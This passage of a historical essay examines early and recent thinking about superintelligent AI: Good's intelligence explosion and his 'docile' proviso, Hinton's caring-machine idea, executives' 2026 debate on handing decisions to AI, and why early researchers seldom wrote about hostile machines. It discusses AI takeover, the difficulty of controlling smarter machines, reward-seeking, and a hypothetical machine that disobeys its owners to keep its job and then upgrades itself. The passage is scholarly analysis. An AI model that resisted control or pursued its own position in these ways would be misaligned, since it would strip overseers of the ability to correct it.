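This improves considerably on Minsky's line because it doesn't leave the machines' concern for people to luck. A baby gets its way because its mother cares what happens to it, not because it can overpower or outthink her. Hinton does not assume that machines will come to care about people in this way as they become more intelligent. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them, not with people's well-being. Developers would therefore have to build the care in, and nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

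They would also have to make it last. Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive would endure in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). A partial answer is that a machine that truly cared about people would have reason to preserve that care, just as a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, because she can see what would happen to the child. But the machine might still damage the drive by accident while improving something else, and if its care was slightly wrong to begin with, it would preserve that mistake too.

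TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a prediction tool. If it is only a tool, talk of instincts is misplaced, but a tool that acts on goals would still need suitable goals.

A good mother, unlike a pet owner, wants her child to grow up and eventually do without her, and she lets it take risks to learn. If machines remained far ahead of people, their human children would never grow up, and a mother who treats her adult son as an infant is not much better than Williamson's robots. Hinton's comparison works best if the machines want people to run as much of their own lives as possible, including the parts they run badly.

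### Handing over the decisions

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up some of those decisions willingly. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars have fewer accidents.

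Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, named after Brautigan's poem, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in people, a job similar to that of Asimov's Machines.

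Leaders of rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society but often favours letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused his rivals of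 repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

The executives all say they want people to stay in charge, but they all sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei's distinction is sensible, and it explains why the car example proves less than its supporters hope. Everyone agrees that a car should arrive without hurting anyone, so accident figures can settle whether the machine is better, but no such figures can settle how much a country should spend on its old people.

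But many jobs involve both performing a task and governing. A system that sets interest rates or decides which patients a hospital treats first is also deciding who gains and who loses. Without ever voting to put computers in power, the officials and generals in Darrach's article delegate one task after another to them, each for a good practical reason, until nobody can safely switch the computers off. A country that wanted to use Amodei's distinction would need to check regularly whether people could still take back each job, and to keep some of them in practice.

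They would also need to understand what they were taking back. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years people will have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science, although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats". A house cat already lives like this, knowing where its food is but not how the household pays for it. People could still hold elections, but they would have little idea what they were voting about.

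## Why do hostile or indifferent machines appear so rarely in these writings?

Most of the dangers described so far come from novelists, critics of the field or people writing after 1980. AI researchers hardly ever described a machine that was hostile to people, and only a little more often one that harmed them through indifference. Some of the exceptions are famous. Turing said in 1951, before the field had a name, that we should expect machines to take control. Wiener, a critic of the field, imagined a machine that would win a nuclear war at the cost of human survival. Minsky, if *Life* quoted him correctly, told a journalist that people would need luck even to become pets. I. J. Good is harder to discount, because he twice raised the survival of humanity in technical papers about how to build the machines.

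### Utopia or extermination

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they were already discussing intelligent machines then. On 17 December 1958, Good gave a lecture about the perceptron at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. The perceptron was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial nerve cells that would learn to tell shapes apart. Most of the lecture is about brains and how far to imitate them. The only machine that Good said had shaken him was one that somebody might build to simulate an animal with very few nerve cells, a large steel lobster wandering around Westchester County.

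Near the end of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted that once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled it, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

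He didn't think this was far off. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He also expected the change to be sudden, because a mechanical brain would probably not be much use until it was close to a critical size. People would then go very quickly from having no good machines to having many excellent ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

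Good agreed with Samuel that machines would get their aims from people. Samuel took this as proof that people were safe, but Good saw that somebody might fail to supply the right aim. His machines could exterminate people without hating them, because nobody had given them the aim of serving people.

He didn't explain how to give a machine an aim. Earlier in the lecture he had defined learning as an organization with an aim improving its procedure for achieving that aim. By this definition, learning doesn't change the aim. But he was interested in machines that learn by reward, and suggested that one might reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences. Such a machine could become very good at earning its reward, but whether this served people would depend on what the reward was for.

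### The last invention

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He began by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

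The first step is sound. A machine that designs better than the people who built it should be able to improve on their work. Whether the improvements continue depends on how quickly the task gets harder. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the score more than doubles in eight generations and keeps growing. But if the first improvement is worth 10 points and each later one is half as large as the one before, the score never reaches 120. Good needed a reason to expect something like the first pattern, and his definition doesn't provide one.

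This matters less than it might seem, because a machine that scores 100 already surpasses everyone, and people would have to control it whether or not an explosion followed. The explosion would mainly give them less time to learn how.

Good answered two objections. The British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He also recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that an egotistical machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This reply preserves his argument for an intelligence explosion, but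 a machine that disobeys its owners to protect its position and then upgrades itself is not docile.

Requiring the machine to be "docile" leaves much unsolved. People would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on its answer only if they already had enough control to make it answer honestly. They would also have to judge the answer, and if the machine was much cleverer than they were, a bad plan might look as convincing as a good one. An obedient machine could also produce results people didn't want, as Wiener's bottle factory did by following its owner's instructions exactly. Even if the first machine was docile, the machines it designed might not be, and those would be the ones that mattered after an intelligence explosion.

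Still, the idea has some value. People can often check a proof they could never have found, and a machine only slightly cleverer than they are might suggest methods of control they could test before building a stronger one. This would take time, which is another reason for the longer transition Good had recommended in 1959. His earlier advice was also better because a machine that aims to serve people has a reason to help them control it, while one that merely does as it is told may not.

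Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending £100 million. But Good added that the machine's value might be negative, since it might make the human race redundant. A one-in-a-billion chance of an equally large disaster would cancel the expected gain, so the possible benefit is not a reason to go ahead until somebody has compared the two chances.

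Good eventually decided that the machine's effect on humanity would probably be bad. In 1998 he wrote some biographical notes in the third person for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. His assistant later gave a copy to Barrat, whose account of them is the only one we have. Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. He blamed the danger on the builders, not on malice in the machines. His 1965 proviso had assumed that people would insist on a docile machine, but countries in a race might not wait for one. When Virginia Tech, where he had taught, reissued the paper's opening in 2005, it still said that human survival depended on building the machine.

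### What researchers said when somebody asked them

In 1965 Good, himself a member of the field, followed his remark about docility by writing that it was curious how seldom people made "this point" outside science fiction. He may have meant the point about control or the whole argument about the last invention, but in either case he had noticed an omission.

A 1972 poll suggests that researchers thought about dangerous machines more than they wrote about them. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Donald Michie of Edinburgh reported the following year. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most also expected success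 in the field to enrich human intellectual and cultural life.

The poll has serious limits. Nobody knows how the sixty-seven were chosen or how many skipped the question, and "takeover" could mean a revolt, an accident or the kind of gradual surrender Minsky described to *Life*. Still, about half of those who answered thought the danger was more than negligible, and probably very few of them published anything about it.

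In June 1972, ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Michie had spent almost two years arranging it, and the papers he selected included Good's and an essay by Weizenbaum. The participants raised ethical questions about their own work, and their worries included political megalomaniacs using intelligent machines, but they recommended putting off action until the machines were more capable. Powell found that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker, although one later history says he refused to attend because it was too soon to speculate.

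The most systematic study of the period focused less on takeovers. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked experts when various products would appear and how they would affect society. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered and can then revise their answers. The four researchers described what appears to be the same study to engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). Forty-one AI experts took part, though the three rounds took about five hours to complete and some experts answered half-heartedly.

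For a workshop that ran alongside the survey, the researchers invented a company called International Artificial Intelligence Products. It had hired some of the best people in the field, and its directors had to choose which of 21 products to sell. The options included a talking typewriter, a robot tutor, an automatic diagnostician and a machine with an animal's brain and visual system attached.

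The IEEE Spectrum article lists many possible harms. Workers might lose their jobs, governments might use automatic identification to monitor people, and a few people might make most of the decisions. Society might come to depend completely on machines for economic forecasts. People who got conversation, companionship and even "physical gratification" from machines might see less of each other, and might wonder what was still special about being human. The researchers also worried about physical safety, because some mobile robots were already fast and strong enough to injure anyone in their way. They suggested a review board like those in medicine.

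The article does not mention a machine that pursues a goal its owners never intended, or one that pursues its assigned goal in a way they would hate. It comes closest when the researchers discuss devices that need a formula for making judgments, and ask who will decide whether the formula is antisocial and how anyone will check. This is very close to Wiener's question about the bottle factory, but they give it only two sentences.

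The method probably contributed to the omission, because a list of products leads people to ask who will buy each one, whose job it will take and whether it might hurt a child. The researchers could imagine machines with aims. One of them, L. Stephen Coles, told an audience at Caltech the following March that computers would have autonomous internal objectives. They also knew that colleagues had been thinking about the longer term, since the 1973 paper mentions Michie's poll, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*.

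### Quotations are not a sample

We should be careful about saying how rare the warnings were, because nobody has counted them. Later writers quote striking passages, which may be unusual for their authors as well as for the field.

Famous forecasts of when machines would match people can be misleading. Simon predicted twenty years, but most of the sixty-three experts who answered a similar question in Michie's poll expected it to take longer. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, reports that one expected adult human-level AI within ten years, sixteen chose twenty years, twenty chose fifty, and twenty-six chose more than fifty. As AI Impacts points out, those sixty-three answers far outnumber the eleven other forecasts from before 1980 in a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

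Partial quotation can also remove a warning. Barrat complains that people who quote Good's sentence about the last invention usually stop before the part about docility. A reader who knows only the shortened version will count Good among the optimists. But someone collecting warnings will quote Good, Wiener and Minsky, and may leave the impression that everyone was worried. Most technical papers didn't mention the subject, so they don't get quoted on it.

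A better test would take every paper in a series, such as Edinburgh's *Machine Intelligence* volumes, and record what each says about the consequences of success, if anything. Until someone does that, the safest claim is that few of the passages people still read from AI researchers of the period about life with superhuman machines describe a hostile or indifferent one. Several explanations are plausible, and they don't all explain the same thing.

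### No malice, no danger

Researchers seldom imagined hostile machines, and they had good reason not to expect malice. People become jealous, vengeful and ambitious partly because they inherit the capacity from ancestors who found it useful. Programs have no such ancestors, and researchers knew that the programs they wrote held no grudges. If McCarthy was right that each emotion takes separate and difficult programming, nobody was likely to build a resentful robot by mistake.

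These writers tended to treat malice as the only way a machine could be dangerous. Samuel denied that machines have a will, but that did not answer the example of the bottle factory. Even Neisser, who was much more critical of computers, thought a machine with a human mind would be no more frightening than a person. Both were looking for bad character in the machine, and someone who finds none will think the question is closed. This explains why indifferent machines, as well as hostile ones, appear so rarely.

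Wiener and Good count against this explanation, since both could imagine a catastrophe without a villain. Samuel's colleagues were also losing faith in the premise behind his reassurance. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that Samuel's own checkers program had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", because it learned to play far better than Samuel. Researchers who agreed with Michie could no longer cite that doctrine as a reason to expect machines to be harmless. Most of them seem to have taken the program as good news about learning without considering what it implied about danger.

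### A danger without a picture

Frankenstein's monster and Čapek's robots had made the hostile machine familiar. The indifferent machine had no equally memorable example, so Wiener had to explain it with stories about a monkey's paw and a genie, which Samuel took literally.

The reading for Lake Como supports this explanation. Powell notes that Michie overlooked much of the existing work on scientists' responsibilities, including Wiener's 1960 paper. Michie did include two technical papers that said nothing about social effects. The group therefore had Good's page on ultraintelligent machines but not Wiener's essay, which explained most clearly how an obedient machine could ruin its owner.

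Powell reports that a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh, described how horse-drawn buses had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, which made people ill. Nobody had wanted this harm, and the buses had worked well. Unlike a bus, though, a machine that searches for the best way to reach a goal might choose a harmful one without caring about the harm.

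Suitable pictures did exist, which counts against this explanation. Millions of people had seen Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and can't stop it from flooding the house, though it has no grudge against him. Jack Williamson's fiction about robots that smother people in care had been in print since 1947. People could also have drawn the idea from their own behaviour, since a builder who drains a marsh harms the frogs in it, usually without hating them.

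Researchers even met indifference in their own work, when Samuel's checkers program put off winning and Sussman's block-stacking program undid its own progress. But they called it a bug, something a programmer finds and fixes before trying again. That may explain the rarity of indifferent machines in their writings better than the lack of a picture does. It fits what Samuel and Sussman did, and treating indifference as a bug worked well for machines that could do no harm while somebody looked for the mistake. It doesn't explain why hostile machines are missing, because people don't see a figure like Frankenstein's monster as a programming error.

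### Fear as an obstacle to research

Some researchers thought the public's fears were a kind of superstition that might stop useful work. In *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, included in the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation was unusually open about wanting to improve the climate for artificial intelligence research. He wasn't trying to convert everyone who denied that machines could think, but he wanted them to tolerate people who wanted to find out.

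A writer with that aim is unlikely to discuss extermination at length. Samuel's reply to Wiener, with its remarks about genies and magic, has a similar tone. McCarthy's alarm at Weizenbaum's moral objections shows that the worry about research lasted into the 1970s.

This explanation would apply to both hostile and indifferent machines, because a nervous public won't distinguish between a robot that hates people and one that ignores their interests. It also fits the poll, since a scientist could tick "substantial" on a questionnaire without alarming anyone but might hesitate to say the same in an article.

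Armer's paper is weaker evidence than it first appears. He was mainly answering people who said that machines could never think, and they had no reason to fear superhuman ones. Answering them meant arguing that machines might become very capable, which if anything makes the question of control more pressing. A wish to protect the field might explain why Armer avoided that question, but not why Michie, who defended the field as hard as anyone, spent two years organizing a meeting about threats to humanity, or why Good published his remarks in a respectable technical series.

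These writings also don't show what people believed. Samuel's articles would read the same whether he called the fear of machines superstitious to protect research or because he thought it was, though he kept making the argument long after he left IBM.

### Nearer worries

Researchers who did worry in public usually worried about jobs, or about what people would do with the machines. Donald Michael, who was not an AI researcher, focused on the same worries in *Cybernation* (1962), a report for a Californian institute that studied democracy, even though he had read Wiener closely. He quoted Wiener on learning machines that escape their makers' control, and took no comfort in the idea that people would always be cleverer than machines because they had built them. He expected machines to do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees within two decades, and said that nobody knew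 where the process would stop.

He then moved on to the problems he considered less obvious and more urgent: unemployment among factory workers and middle managers, what people would do with their free time, and whether voters could still understand decisions that governments made with computers. These were sensible priorities for a report that looked twenty years ahead, because a machine in 1962 could replace a factory worker without being nearly intelligent enough to take control.

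The researchers' expectations also help explain why such machines are rare in these writings. Most of the experts in Michie's poll thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away, and Firschein and colleagues described machines as still remote from the complexity of human thought. Most of the field was occupied with the "combinatorial explosion" rather than Good's intelligence explosion. Michie called it the researcher's natural enemy, because the number of possibilities a program has to consider grows so fast that it can never get through them. Researchers who were struggling to make a program finish a simple puzzle had little reason to worry about how to stop it.

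The remoteness of superhuman machines is a good explanation for why researchers wrote so little about them, but a poor one for why the little they wrote was so cheerful. Once a writer imagines a time when machines outthink people, its dangers are no more remote than its benefits. Fredkin, who gave his imagined robot a handle, could as easily have given it harmful aims. Moravec imagined machines that brought the dead back to life, so he can't have left out dangers because they seemed too remote.

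This explanation also fails for those who expected superhuman machines soonest, since they had the most reason to worry about them. Good did worry, but Simon, who expected such machines by about 1985, took human control for granted. More than a quarter of the experts in the poll expected human-level AI within twenty years, well within their own working lives.

### The people who paid

The last explanation is that researchers told their sponsors and customers what they wanted to hear. The clearest example is Samuel, who worked for a company that sold computers to nervous managers. Powell makes a related argument about the meeting on Lake Como. She thinks the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, and that threats to their funding were one motive, along with their own political ideas about the future. While Michie was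 negotiating for money from the Rockefeller Foundation, the topic in the meeting's title also changed from the "social responsibility" of people who worked on machine intelligence to the "social implications" of their research, which sounds less like an accusation and left room for benefits.

"Disingenuous" may be too harsh for some of them, who may have gone to the meeting to find out whether anything needed doing and honestly decided that it didn't yet. But it is suspicious that a group that met to discuss threats to humanity found that the right time to act was always later, when waiting also put no grants at risk.

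Financial incentives would discourage people from discussing either hostile or indifferent machines, and might do so without anyone lying. A researcher with room for only one prediction at the end of a grant application will probably choose a pleasant one. That would account for the cheerfulness that the previous explanation can't. This explanation works less well for writers with no obvious financial motive, such as Asimov, who was under no pressure from a computer company when he wondered whether it was time for people to make way for kinder machines.

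Sponsors also didn't always demand or get reassurance. The Rockefeller Foundation knowingly paid for a discussion of the harm that machine intelligence might do. The plainest warning by any researcher of the period, Good's sentence about utopia or extermination, comes from a lecture that an IBM department sponsored and IBM printed in June 1959. Fifteen months later Samuel, who worked for IBM, published a reply to Wiener that missed the point Good had made, though he may not have seen the lecture.
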